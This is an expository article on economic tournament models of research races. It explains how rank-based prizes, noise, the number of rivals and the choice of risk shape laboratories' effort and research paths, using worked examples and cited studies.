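# Tournament models of research races: how rank-based prizes shape effort, risk and the choice of research path

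## The parts of a tournament model of research

A tournament, or contest, is a competition in which rewards depend on how results rank against each other, not on their absolute quality. Economists first developed the theory to study careers inside firms and patent races between companies, and have since applied it to sport, lawsuits, lobbying and science. In research, the theory relates the rewards for coming first, second or third to how hard laboratories work, what risks they take and which lines of research they pursue.

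Suppose that two laboratories, A and B, are each trying to build a better battery. On a fixed day next year a sponsor will pay £10 million to the one whose battery stores more energy per kilogram, and £2 million to the other. The laboratories are the participants. Each chooses an effort, which stands for everything it can do to improve the result it should expect: staff, equipment, hours at the bench. Effort has a cost, and each further improvement costs more than the one before. Whatever else moves the outcome counts as noise, whether it is a contaminated sample, a lucky choice of additive or an error in the sponsor's measurements. The simplest model adds the two together:

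result = effort + noise

Effort is measured in the same units as the result, and noise averages zero, so a laboratory with an effort of 300 watt-hours per kilogram produces, on average, a battery with 300 watt-hours per kilogram. Suppose laboratory A puts in 300 and laboratory B puts in 290. If A's noise is −15 and B's is +5, the results are 285 and 295, and B takes first place despite putting in less effort. A wins only if its lead in effort, here 10, is bigger than B's lead in noise.

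The order of the results determines each laboratory's rank, and the prize schedule lists the reward for each rank. A winner-take-all schedule gives everything to first place. It is the usual simplification for patents and for scientific priority, the credit for publishing first. Hill and Stein investigate how priority affects quality in *Race to the Bottom*.

### Pay by rank and pay by output

The sponsor could instead have offered a fixed sum for every watt-hour per kilogram. B's battery would then earn slightly more than A's, and a further unit of quality would be worth the same to either laboratory, whatever the other had achieved. Under the rank prizes, B's ten-unit lead earns it £8 million more than A, as would a lead of one unit or a hundred. One more improvement is therefore worth nothing to a laboratory that is sure of first place, but may be worth millions to one just behind its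 rival.

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, developed the theory of rank-based pay with office careers rather than laboratories in mind. In their model, a worker invests in skill when young, and lifetime output equals that investment plus luck. The employer sees the output but cannot tell how much came from investment and how much from luck. The employer announces a winner's prize and a loser's prize in advance, and two workers compete for them.

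The theory explains the pay of company presidents. Lazear and Rosen observe that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day they become president, even though their skill does not. The raise makes more sense as a prize that motivates the people still competing for the job, and it would motivate them even if the president were no more productive than before.

They had two further reasons to expect rank-order pay. The first is that ranking people can be cheaper than measuring what each of them produced. Salespeople, whose sales are easy to count, typically earn piece rates (a payment per unit of output), whereas an executive's contribution to a whole company's profits is very hard to isolate. The second is that shared luck doesn't affect a comparison between workers. If a bad year lowers everyone's output by the same amount, piece-rate earnings fall but the ranking stays the same. Suppose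 that individual luck has variance *s* and shared luck has variance *c*, where variance measures how widely a random quantity scatters. The variance due to luck is then *s* + *c* for one worker's output and 2*s* for the difference between two workers' outputs, so the comparison is a less noisy signal of effort whenever *c* is larger than *s*.

Lazear and Rosen proved that, for workers who are indifferent to risk, the best pair of rank-order prizes and the best piece rate produce the same, efficient level of effort. The proof assumes that employers compete for workers and adjust the gap between the prizes. If an employer sets the gap too wide, workers put in too much effort and would do better elsewhere. Research prizes are often not set this way. A patent's value depends on the market for the product and on patent law, and neither is designed to produce the level of effort that would be best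 for society. Applying the efficiency result to research therefore requires a separate argument.

The measurement argument for ranking does apply to research, at least where a sponsor sets the prize. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, begins with the fact that research contracts are hard to write because the sponsor cannot observe the work and a court cannot verify the value of the results. A fixed prize for the best entry avoids both problems. Keller's review of innovation tournaments describes one such competition from the early 1990s, for a refrigerator that would use 25 to 50 per cent less electricity and no chlorofluorocarbons. Two of the 14 contestants, Whirlpool and Frigidaire, went through to compete, and Whirlpool won. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway had used much the same principle in 1829, when it offered £500 for the best engine.

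### Races for the earliest date

In all these competitions the deadline is fixed and quality varies. Much research instead has a fixed standard, such as a vaccine that protects or a device that qualifies for a patent, and an uncertain date. Keller, following Taylor, reserves the word "tournament" for competitions with a fixed deadline and calls those with a fixed standard "races". A bigger prize raises expected quality in a fixed-deadline competition and shortens the expected wait in a race. In terms of ranking, however, a research race is also a tournament, in which the earliest success ranks first. Scoring each laboratory by the inverse of its development time keeps the convention that higher results win, so a laboratory that needs four years scores 1/4 and one that needs five scores 1/5.

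The standard model of such a race comes from Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*. Several identical firms each spend a sum at the start, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Completion dates are random, but a firm's spending sets its success rate, which is roughly its chance of succeeding in the next short stretch of time if it has not succeeded yet. A firm's chance of coming first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. If firm A's rate is 0.3 a year and firm B's is 0.2, the rates add up to 0.5, so the first success comes after two years on average, and A's chance of achieving it is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent.

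This looks unlike effort plus noise, but the difference is only one of scale. A firm's development time in Loury's model is a random draw divided by its rate, so the inverse of that time is the rate multiplied by a piece of luck. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log(1/development time) = log(success rate) + noise

Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, derive the same ratio from a model of ranking. They rank contestants by the logarithm of what their effort produces, plus noise from an extreme-value distribution, and show that a contestant's chance of ranking first is their own output divided by total output. Extreme-value distributions describe the best of a large number of tries, which seems a reasonable picture of a laboratory that tests many candidates and keeps the most promising. Fu and Lu also interpret the noise this way,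 as a contestant's "best shot".

Some kinds of contest are strategically equivalent, so theorists can often apply what they prove about one to another. *Strategically Equivalent Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2012) surveys several of these equivalences. They include Baye and Hoppe's 2003 result that, under certain conditions, research tournaments and patent races are the same game as the contest economists use to model lobbying. The equivalence is imperfect because timing matters in a race. A prize next year is worth more than the same prize in ten years, so firms care when the race ends as well as who wins. They may also be able to stop spending once it is over.

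### Best response and equilibrium

The best amount for a laboratory to spend depends on what its rival spends. Suppose laboratories A and B compete for a winner-take-all prize of £100 million, each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and neither gets its money back. If B spends £16 million and A spends £24 million, A wins with probability 24/40, so its expected prize is £60 million and its expected gain after costs is £36 million. Any other amount would leave A worse off, though only slightly at £20 million or £30 million. A participant's best response is the choice that gives it the highest expected gain, given what the others do, so A's best response to £16 million is £24 million.

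If B spends *b* million, A's best response in this example is to spend √(100*b*) − *b* million. This is 16 million when B spends 4 million, and also when B spends 64 million, because a very heavy spender is hardly worth competing with. If B spends 100 million, A's best response is to spend nothing.

The pair 24 and 16 will not last, though, because once A spends 24, B's best response is about 25, and A will then want to adjust too. The only pair at which neither has a reason to change is 25 and 25. This pair is an equilibrium, meaning that each participant's choice is a best response to the others'. In Chowdhury and Sheremeta's general version, each of the two players spends a quarter of the prize and expects a net gain of another quarter.

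An equilibrium need not be a good outcome for the competitors. If both laboratories had spent £5 million, each would still have won half the time and would have expected a net £45 million instead of £25 million. But a laboratory whose rival spends £5 million does best by spending about £17 million, so neither would keep to £5 million unless something bound it to do so.

Not every contest has a settled equilibrium of this kind. Lazear and Rosen write, "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor." With very little noise, slightly more effort than the rival's almost guarantees first place. Each participant outdoes the other until one of them would do better to give up. The other can then relax, and the escalation starts again. With enough noise, effort settles at a level that depends on the gap between the prizes and on how widely luck varies.

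Equilibrium predictions can also depend on details that look minor. Loury asked how much competition is good for innovation, a question on which Adam Smith's case against monopoly conflicts with Joseph Schumpeter's view that firms innovate because they hope for a temporary monopoly. His model predates the theory of rank-order pay, as he circulated a working paper in November 1976 under the same title as his 1979 article. In the article, Loury concludes that each firm spends less as rivals are added, but the first success still comes sooner because more firms are trying.

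Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed how firms pay for research. In their model, most of the cost is a running expense that stops as soon as any firm succeeds. This reverses the earlier conclusion, so each firm spends more when it has more rivals. When a firm has paid everything up front, an extra rival lowers its chance of winning the prize but leaves its costs unchanged. When a firm pays as it goes, an extra rival also reduces its costs by shortening the race, and makes going slowly riskier because another firm may finish first. Whether newcomers make existing laboratories work harder may therefore depend on whether the money goes into a building or into salaries. In both models, each firm spends more than would be best for society, given the number of firms.

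### Effort, risk and research path

A real laboratory decides how much to spend, how much risk to take and which research path to follow. It may, for instance, choose between a modest improvement that will almost certainly work and a radical one that probably will not. A research path is a technical approach to the goal, with its own chance of success.

In the founding models, participants chose only their effort. Lazear and Rosen note in a footnote that the worker cannot choose the variance of luck. In Loury's race, a firm that spends more gets a higher success rate, and that rate fixes both the average completion date and the spread around it, so the firm cannot choose a project that will finish either very early or very late. Loury also treats the firms' luck as independent, so one firm's failure is no evidence about another's prospects, which is hard to believe when two laboratories are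 testing the same material.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that these races also lack any effect of a firm's past research on its present chance of discovery. A firm with ten years of work behind it has the same chance as a newcomer with the same budget. No firm can get ahead, so none can base its decisions on whether it is ahead or behind.

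By the mid-1980s, economists were modeling R&D contests in which firms also chose their risk. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) treats such choices much more generally. Each player picks an entire probability distribution of results and incurs a cost that depends on the distribution's shape, so raising the average and widening the spread are part of one decision. Rank-order tournaments are a special case, and in the research version, players choose distributions over discovery times.

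Even there, the players' results are independent draws. To describe the choice of a research path, a model must also include the correlation between those results, meaning how strongly the players' successes and failures go together. If A and B both bet on one battery chemistry and it turns out to be a dead end, they both fail. If B moved to a different chemistry with the same odds, its own chance of a good battery would stay the same, but it would be more likely to have one when A does not.

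## How effort and luck set the chance of winning

When a result is effort plus noise, laboratory A beats laboratory B whenever its lead in effort is bigger than B's lead in noise. B's lead in noise is itself random, being the difference between two draws of luck. Let G be the distribution of that difference, so that G(*x*) is the probability that it comes out below *x*. If A's effort is *e*₁ and B's is *e*₂, then

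A's chance of winning = G(*e*₁ − *e*₂)

Suppose each laboratory's noise is drawn independently from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The variances of independent draws add, so the difference between the two laboratories' noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. With equal efforts, each laboratory wins half the time. A laboratory that leads by one unit of effort wins 76 per cent of the time, rising to 92 per cent with a lead of two units and 98 per cent with a lead of three. The first unit adds 26 percentage points to the chance of winning, and the third adds only 6.

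### The effort condition

How much effort is worth making depends on the slope of G, which is the density *g* of the difference in noise. A little extra effort raises A's chance of winning by *g*(*e*₁ − *e*₂) per unit, and winning instead of losing is worth the gap between the two prizes. A therefore gains by adding effort until the cost of one more unit, the marginal cost, equals the gap multiplied by this density. The same holds for B. If their costs are the same, they choose the same effort, and the difference between their efforts is zero. This gives the condition that Lazear and Rosen derived:

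marginal cost of effort = (first prize − second prize) × *g*(0)

The number *g*(0) measures how often luck leaves the two laboratories almost level. Slightly more effort changes who wins only in those cases, so a laboratory deciding whether to work slightly harder needs to consider only them.

Suppose the winner receives 1 and the loser nothing, and an effort of *e* costs *e*²/2, so its marginal cost is *e*. Each laboratory chooses the effort at which marginal cost equals *g*(0). With normal noise of standard deviation 1, *g*(0) is 1/(2√π), or 0.282, so each laboratory chooses an effort of 0.282 at a cost of 0.04. It wins half the time, so its expected gain is 0.46. Halving the noise makes near-ties twice as common and doubles effort to 0.564. The cost rises fourfold to 0.16, and the expected gain falls to 0.34 because each laboratory still wins half the time.

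The prizes enter the condition only through the gap between them. If the sponsor of the battery competition added £5 million to both prizes, neither laboratory would work harder, though the extra money might attract a laboratory that would otherwise have stayed out. A sponsor who wants the same effort in a noisier competition has to widen the gap. If the noise is normally distributed, the gap must grow in proportion to the standard deviation.

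The condition also shows that, in this model, a head start reduces both laboratories' effort by the same amount. If A begins one unit ahead, extra effort raises either laboratory's chance of winning at a rate of *g*(1), or 0.22, per unit, and both choose an effort of 0.22. With a head start of two units, both choose 0.10. The leader works less because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard works less because it will probably lose.

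### When there is too little luck

Less noise means more effort, but the effort condition behind this result fails well before a sponsor has removed all the noise. At a standard deviation of 0.25, the condition gives an effort of 1.13 for each laboratory. That effort costs 0.64, while the expected prize is only 0.5, so either laboratory would do better to stay out of the race.

If B gives up, A's best response is to cut its effort to about 0.47, which is enough to make an upset unlikely. But B can then profitably return with an effort of 0.78. A's best response to that is 0.97, and B's best response to 0.97 is 1.08. A cannot break even by going higher, so it gives up, and B can cut its effort. No pair of efforts is a best response on both sides, so there is no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random.

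The condition compares an effort level only with slightly higher and slightly lower ones. As Keller notes, it identifies a local optimum, and the variance of the noise must be high enough for that optimum to be the best choice overall. With little noise, the slope of G is steep near a tie and almost flat elsewhere, so a contestant loses by cutting effort slightly but may gain by cutting it a lot. In Lazear and Rosen's terms, the best response has a sharp break.

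In the example, total effort is highest near the point where the pure equilibrium disappears, when the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 0.28. Each laboratory's effort is then close to 1 and uses up almost all of its expected prize. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, report that Morgan, Tumlinson and Vardy showed in 2018 that effort peaks at the smallest amount of noise that still allows a pure equilibrium in which everyone takes part. With less noise, some players drop out and effort falls, so making the harder worker more certain to win can work against a sponsor who wants high effort.

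### Ratio and logit formulas

Normal noise is a natural assumption but awkward to work with, because G has no simple formula and the chance of beating several rivals is even more complicated. Most work on contests instead uses a formula in which a participant's chance of winning is its share of some total. There are at least three ways to derive such a formula, and they correspond to rather different pictures of research.

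In Loury's race, firm A, with a success rate of 0.3 a year, beats firm B, with a rate of 0.2, 60 per cent of the time. Discovery times are exponential, so neither firm's rate changes during the race. In any short stretch of time, A is one and a half times as likely to succeed as B, so if one of them succeeds then, there is a 60 per cent chance that it is A. This probability is the same for every stretch, so it is also A's chance of winning the whole race. Knowing the date of the first success therefore doesn't help to identify which firm achieved it.

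If the firms discount future money at 10 per cent a year, the discount rate is added to the denominator. A's chance at the prize is then worth 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2), or half the prize in today's money. It is worth less than the full prize because B may win first and because the prize arrives only after a delay.

In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1999) leave out time and treat research as a number of random draws. Suppose A tests 30 materials and B tests 20, all from the same pool, and each laboratory enters its best. Each of the 50 materials is equally likely to be the best, so A has a 30/50, or 60 per cent, chance of winning, however much the materials differ in quality. Fullerton and McAfee used this model to study laboratories with different costs and how a sponsor could select the best laboratories by auctioning the right to take part.

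The remaining way is to keep effort plus noise but change the noise. If it follows the extreme-value distribution that Fu and Lu used, also known as the Gumbel distribution, then

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(μ(*e*₂ − *e*₁)))

This is the logit formula, in which μ, the contest sensitivity, measures how strongly a lead raises the odds of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, set out this derivation beside the one with normal noise, and suggest that the normal version is less popular mainly because it has no explicit formula. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. If μ is 1.13, the slope at a tie is the same as in the normal example, and leads of one, two and three units win 76, 91 and 97 per cent of the time, compared with 76, 92 and 98 per cent with normal noise. They differ mainly in the tail, where a laboratory three units behind has about a 3 per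 cent chance of winning with Gumbel noise and under 2 per cent with normal noise.

Gumbel noise also links the logit formula to the model of random draws. The best of *n* draws from a Gumbel distribution follows the same distribution shifted upwards by log(*n*)/μ. A laboratory's best result from *n* draws is therefore log(*n*)/μ plus Gumbel noise. Replacing effort with log(*n*)/μ in the logit formula gives the first laboratory a chance of winning of *n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), as before.

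The ratio formula can also include a sensitivity, as an exponent on each laboratory's spending. In the earlier example, A spent £24 million against B's £16 million and won 60 per cent of the time. With an exponent of 2 it would win 69 per cent of the time, and with an exponent of 1/2 only 55 per cent. Jia and colleagues describe the two extremes. As the exponent approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which spending makes no difference. As it grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the biggest spender is certain to win and no laboratory's spending is refunded. Like the earlier case without luck, this contest has no pure equilibrium.

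The agreement between the three models is weak evidence that the formula is right for any particular contest, because their assumptions may not hold. A laboratory that learns as it goes does not have a constant success rate, and one that chooses its materials intelligently does not draw at random from a common pool.

### More rivals

With the ratio formula, an exponent of 1 and a prize of £100 million, two laboratories spend £25 million each, three spend about £22 million each, and ten spend £9 million each. Each laboratory spends less as rivals are added, but total spending rises from £50 million to £67 million and then to £90 million. This pattern depends on the noise, although textbooks often present it as the general effect of competition.

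*The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) extended the effort condition to any number of identical players. A laboratory wins if it beats its best rival, which in equilibrium is the luckiest one because all the laboratories make the same effort. A little more effort changes the outcome only if the laboratory's own luck would have left it level with that rival. The marginal benefit of effort is therefore the prize multiplied by the density of noise, averaged over the luck that the luckiest rival might have.

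As more rivals join, the luckiest of them gets luckier, so the effect on effort depends on how common such good luck is. If all levels of luck between a floor and a ceiling are equally likely, the number of rivals doesn't change individual effort. Each new rival makes everyone work harder if higher levels of luck are increasingly likely, and less hard if they are increasingly unlikely. If luck follows a symmetric curve that rises and then falls, such as a bell curve, individual effort is the same with three players as with two, and declines as more join.

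Total effort also depends on the failure rate of the noise. In engineering, the failure rate describes how likely a machine is to break down now, given that it has lasted this long. Here it describes how likely a draw of luck is to be only just above some level, given that it is at least that high. In a normal distribution the failure rate rises with the level, so a laboratory with luck above 3 is very unlikely to have luck above 4. In a heavy-tailed distribution it eventually falls, so a laboratory whose luck exceeds a high level probably exceeds it by a lot.

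Ryvkin and Drugov proved that total effort rises as players are added if the failure rate rises and marginal cost rises at least as steeply as in the *e*²/2 example. Total effort falls as players are added if the failure rate falls and marginal cost rises no more steeply than in that example. The table applies these conditions to a prize of 1 and a cost of *e*²/2. The heavy-tailed noise is their example, in which the probability of luck below *x* is *x*/(1 + *x*).

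| Number of laboratories | Normal noise: each / total | Exponential noise: each / total | Heavy-tailed noise: each / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.28 / 0.85 | 0.33 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.23 / 1.16 | 0.20 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.15 / 1.54 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.18 |

When luck has a heavy-tailed distribution, ten laboratories together do less than a third of the work that two would do. The effect of adding laboratories depends on how it changes the margin between first and second place. With normally distributed luck and many laboratories, the best two results tend to be close, so effort may decide between them. With exponentially distributed luck, the typical margin is the same however many laboratories compete. With heavy tails, a bigger field makes it more likely that one laboratory gets so lucky that a little more effort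 by the others would not close the gap.

Research outcomes may well have heavy tails. Ryvkin and Drugov cite work on patents and inventions finding that a few breakthroughs, among many failed attempts, account for much of the value. They conclude that a sponsor who wants to maximize effort, for instance in an R&D race, might do better to limit entry.

Few sponsors want effort for its own sake, though. A sponsor who wants a good battery cares about the best result, which depends partly on luck unless the noise is only measurement error. In the heavy-tailed example, the median of the best luck in the field rises from 2.4 with two laboratories to 13.9 with ten, while each laboratory's effort falls by only about 0.3. When tails are thin, the gain from luck and the loss of effort are closer in size. In one of Ryvkin and Drugov's examples, with Gumbel noise, the expected best result falls slightly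 as the field grows from three players to six, then starts to rise again.

A laboratory may not know how many rivals it has. In the two-player example with normal noise, suppose that A thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that B exists, and B thinks the same about A. Effort makes no difference if the rival is absent, so each chooses 0.141, half as much as before. Effort rises if a rival becomes more likely. When the number of participants is uncertain, individual effort can therefore rise at first as more participants become likely and then fall, even in cases where it would only fall if everyone knew the number.

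Luck with a higher variance does not always discourage effort, so variance is the wrong measure of noise. The shape of the distribution also matters. Drugov and Ryvkin compare two distributions of luck between −1 and 1, one concentrated around zero and the other concentrated at the extremes, with three times the variance. With two or three players, both distributions produce the same effort. With four, the higher-variance distribution produces more effort (0.71 against 0.61, for a prize of 1 and an effort cost of *e*²/2), because good luck is so common under it that near-ties at the top are frequent.

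One kind of noise is more dispersed than another if the distance between any two of its percentiles, say the 20th and the 70th, is at least as large as the same distance in the other, and larger for some pairs. Drugov and Ryvkin proved that more dispersed noise lowers effort for every number of players and every prize schedule, as long as a pure equilibrium exists, and that no weaker ranking of noise guarantees this. Doubling all the luck in a contest doubles every such distance, which is why effort falls in the simple examples.

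### Searching until a result is good enough

In the models so far, laboratories commit their effort before they see any results. A real laboratory builds a prototype, tests it and then decides whether to build another. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyses a contest of this kind. Each of *N* players pays a cost *c* for every draw from the same distribution, sees how good it is, and either submits it or pays for another. Players can't see their rivals' draws. The best submission wins a prize *W* and the others get nothing.

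Each player needs a standard, a quality above which it stops searching and submits its prototype. Suppose all players use the same one. A prototype exactly at the standard is sure to lose because every rival will submit something better, so submitting it is worth nothing. A player with such a prototype is indifferent between submitting and searching on, so searching on must also be worth nothing.

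This is enough to work out the standard. One more draw costs *c*. Let *p* be the probability that it meets the standard. If it does, the player's submission is as likely to be the best as anyone else's, so it wins *W* with probability 1/*N*. The draw is worth exactly what it costs when *p* × *W*/*N* = *c*, or

*p* = *Nc*/*W*

If the prize is £100 million and each prototype costs £1 million, *p* is 2 per cent with two laboratories. Each laboratory keeps building until it has a prototype in the top 2 per cent, which takes 50 prototypes and £50 million on average. With five laboratories, each stops once it has a prototype in the top 5 per cent, which takes 20 on average. With ten, each stops once it has one in the top 10 per cent, which takes ten on average.

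The laboratories together expect to spend £100 million in every case, which is the whole prize. Competition therefore eliminates their expected profit, which economists call rent. In the ratio contest, two laboratories together spent only half the prize. Each further pound raised a laboratory's chance of winning by less than the one before, so the earlier pounds earned a profit. In the search contest, past spending does not improve the chances of a laboratory that has not yet met its standard. Its next draw costs the same and offers the same chance as the first, so no draw has an expected profit.

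Adding rivals leaves total spending unchanged but makes the winning prototype slightly worse, because each laboratory stops drawing sooner. On average, the winning prototype is in the top 0.7 per cent of possible draws with two laboratories and the top 0.9 per cent with ten.

The shape of the distribution of luck determined the results in Ryvkin and Drugov's model, but it has no effect on these numbers. In their model, effort adds a fixed amount to a contestant's result, and the value of that amount depends on how far apart the rivals' results are. In the search contest, effort gives a laboratory another draw from the common pool. Stretching the top of the distribution so that the best prototypes were ten times better would not change any prototype's rank, so the laboratories would behave exactly as before.

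Unlimited search is an extreme assumption, and Ozdenoren and Erkurt also solve the contest for players who can make only a limited number of draws and submit their best. With this limit, players earn rents again. Suppose each laboratory has time for at most two prototypes, with the prize and the cost as before. By their formula, a laboratory should stop after the first prototype only if it is in the top 10 per cent when two laboratories compete, the top 4 per cent when ten compete, and the top 3.4 per cent when twenty compete. With sixty laboratories, the top third is good enough. Each laboratory's expected profit is about £48 million in a field of two, £8 million in a field of ten and practically nothing in a field of sixty.

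As rivals enter, the standard first rises and then falls. Each newcomer reduces everyone else's chance of winning, which makes a second prototype less worth paying for. But it also makes a mediocre first prototype less likely to win, so a contestant has less to lose by trying again. This second effect is strong only while contestants still earn profits, and it disappears once crowding has eliminated those profits. Taylor concluded in a 1995 analysis of research tournaments that more contestants always lower the standard. Ozdenoren and Erkurt trace this conclusion to a term missing from the derivation, and report that Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor independently found the same omission in 2026.

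The limit on draws also affects how many laboratories a sponsor should want. When search is unlimited and the sponsor sets the prize to suit the size of the field, two laboratories are always best, because two very selective ones find better prototypes than many less selective ones. When each laboratory has only a few attempts, selectivity cannot make up for a small field. A larger field is then better if the tail is heavy enough, because the extra chances at an exceptional result are worth more than the higher standards of a small field.

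## Why a top-heavy prize rewards riskier projects

A laboratory that chooses its own projects has some control over how much its results vary. Suppose a laboratory wins the top prize if it scores more than 2, and it can choose between two projects whose results are normally distributed with an average of 0. The conventional project has a standard deviation of 1, and the speculative one has a standard deviation of 2. The speculative project is a mean-preserving spread of the conventional one, meaning that the average is the same but very good and very bad results are both more likely.

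The conventional project beats 2 only when its luck is more than two standard deviations above average, which happens 2.3 per cent of the time. The speculative project needs luck only one standard deviation above average, so it succeeds 15.9 per cent of the time. These figures are high-reward probabilities, the chance that a result is good enough to take the top prize. If a project has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the score to beat is *t*, then

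high-reward probability = 1 − Φ((*t* − *m*)/*s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below *x*.

The speculative project can be the better choice even if its average score is lower. If its mean falls by 0.5, it still succeeds 10.6 per cent of the time. The mean would have to fall by two units before its chance of success dropped to that of the conventional project. A risk-neutral laboratory paid per unit of score would not accept any reduction in the mean for a wider spread. Under the top prize, a score of −4 earns the same as a score of 1.9, so the laboratory loses nothing when its bad results get worse.

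The wider spread helps more as the score to beat rises. It roughly doubles the chance of success at a score of 1, and multiplies it by seven at 2 and by almost fifty at 3, where the chance rises from 0.13 to 6.7 per cent.

If the score to beat is −1, the comparison reverses. The conventional project succeeds 84 per cent of the time and the speculative one only 69 per cent. An ordinary result already beats that score, so extra spread mostly increases the chance of falling short. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) similarly argue in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* that contestants should maximize variability in weak positions and minimize it in strong ones.

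### The one-half rule

In a tournament, the score needed to win depends on rivals' results, so nobody knows it in advance. How high it is likely to be depends on how many participants win. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, found that participants do better with a riskier distribution of results when fewer than half of them win, and with a safer one when more than half do.

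The score to beat is near the top of the field if one laboratory in ten wins, and near the bottom if nine in ten win. In a symmetric distribution such as the bell curve, half of all results are above average, so the score to beat tends to be above average when fewer than half of the laboratories win. A wider spread then puts more of a laboratory's results above that score.

Suppose three laboratories have the same average result and one of them wins. Each can choose a narrow project, with a standard deviation of 1, or a wide one, with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives laboratory A's chance of winning.

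| Rivals' projects | A chooses narrow | A chooses wide |
|---|---|---|
| Both narrow | 33% | 40% |
| One narrow, one wide | 30% | 36% |
| Both wide | 28% | 33% |

The wide project is better for A in every row, so it is a dominant choice, and A does not need to guess what its rivals will do. Gaba and colleagues found that, in their model, the riskier choice is dominant in general when the proportion of winners is low, and the safer choice is dominant when the proportion is high. If two of the three laboratories won, being the only one to choose the wide project would cut A's chance of winning from 67 to 60 per cent. They also found that a lower correlation with rivals' results helps when there are few winners.

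When all three laboratories choose wide projects, each again has a one-third chance of winning the prize. The extra risk then gives none of them an advantage, although it still affects the quality of the research.

When two equal laboratories compete for one prize, each wins half the time, however widely either's results scatter, because the gap between their results is as likely to favour one as the other. A laboratory that doubled its spread would therefore gain nothing, and it would reduce its chance of winning if it had to give up any of its mean. If the wide project has a mean 0.5 lower, choosing it against one narrow rival lowers the chance of winning from 50 to 41 per cent. Against two narrow rivals, the chance falls from 33 to 31 per cent, but against nine it rises from 10 to 17 per cent. The larger the field, the more average quality a laboratory would give up for a chance at an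 exceptional result.

### Lopsided gambles

The one-half rule depends on symmetry. Suppose laboratory B is certain to score 10. Laboratory A could choose a project that scores 11 with probability 10/11 and 0 otherwise. A's average is still 10, but it now wins about 91 per cent of the time, because the rare zeros offset a one-point gain in all its other results.

Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) note in *Winning ways* that Gaba and colleagues considered symmetric distributions with equal means and limits on the results. Contestants then take either as much risk as possible or none. Changing a contest from one winner in ten to one in five does not affect their choices, because both proportions are below one half.

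In Fang and colleagues' own model, contestants can choose any distribution of results that has a given average and never falls below zero. If some level of performance offered an unusually good chance of a prize relative to how much it adds to the average, everyone would shift towards it, and the extra competition would remove the advantage. In equilibrium, each extra unit of performance therefore adds the same amount to the expected prize.

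With two contestants, results are spread evenly between zero and twice the average. With ten contestants and one winner, results can reach ten times the average, but half are below 2 per cent of the average. If instead everyone except the worst performer wins the same prize, no result is more than 11 per cent above the average, and nine in ten are at least 68 per cent of it. When all winners receive the same prize, the distribution has a long upper tail if fewer than half the contestants win and a long lower tail if more than half do. Each extra contestant in a winner-take-all contest increases risk, even though no more than half the contestants win to begin with.

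*Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) models players who choose when to stop a gamble rather than which one to pick. It proves that they gamble for longer, on average, when rewards are more unequal, and for longest when the winner takes all. If their scores tend to drift downwards as they play, more unequal rewards also lead to worse results on average.

### Choosing effort and risk together

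Two equal laboratories cannot improve their odds by widening the spread of their results, but they may reduce their effort costs. In the earlier example, with a prize of 1 and an effort cost of *e*²/2, each laboratory chose an effort of 0.282 when its noise had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose each laboratory now first chooses a standard deviation of 1 or 2, then sees the other's choice before choosing its effort.

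If A alone chooses a spread of 2, near-ties become rarer and both efforts fall to 0.178. A still wins half the time, but its effort cost falls from 0.040 to 0.016, so its expected gain rises from 0.460 to 0.484. If B also chooses 2, both efforts fall to 0.141, and each laboratory expects to gain 0.490. Each laboratory therefore does better with the wider spread, whatever its rival chooses.

In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) studies tournaments in which participants choose both effort and risk. Under standard tournament rewards, the only equilibrium combines low effort with high risk. The 2000 working-paper version also describes how a sponsor can restore high effort by giving the prize to the participant with the most moderate output, because extreme luck is then no longer an advantage.

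Lower effort does not necessarily make the winning result worse. In the example, the average result halves from 0.282 to 0.141, but the expected value of the better of the two results rises from 0.85 to 1.27. Unless the noise is only measurement error, a sponsor who needs one good battery would prefer the riskier projects, while an employer who needs good work from everybody would not.

Hvide's result depends on what risk costs and who can observe it. Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016) point out in *Grind or Gamble?* that widening the spread is free in Hvide's model but costly in a 2009 model by Gilpatric. They argue that choosing a volatile share instead of a stable one costs an investor nothing, but finding an unusually original product design takes time and money.

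Their example has three contestants, one prize of 360 Danish crowns, and luck that is equally likely to take any value within a range. Each contestant can buy up to 30 units of effort and 30 units of extra spread, and *x* units of either cost *x*²/20 crowns. The predicted choice is 30 units of effort and only 10 of spread. If spread were free, each contestant would take all 30 units of it, and effort would fall to 22.5.

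The argument for two equal laboratories also requires each to see the other's risk before choosing its effort. A saves money by choosing a wider spread because B responds by working less. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, call this the "effort effect" and use "likelihood effect" for the change in the odds of winning. They assume that risk is visible, and suggest that R&D firms often learn of a rival's approach from patents, announcements or industry rumours.

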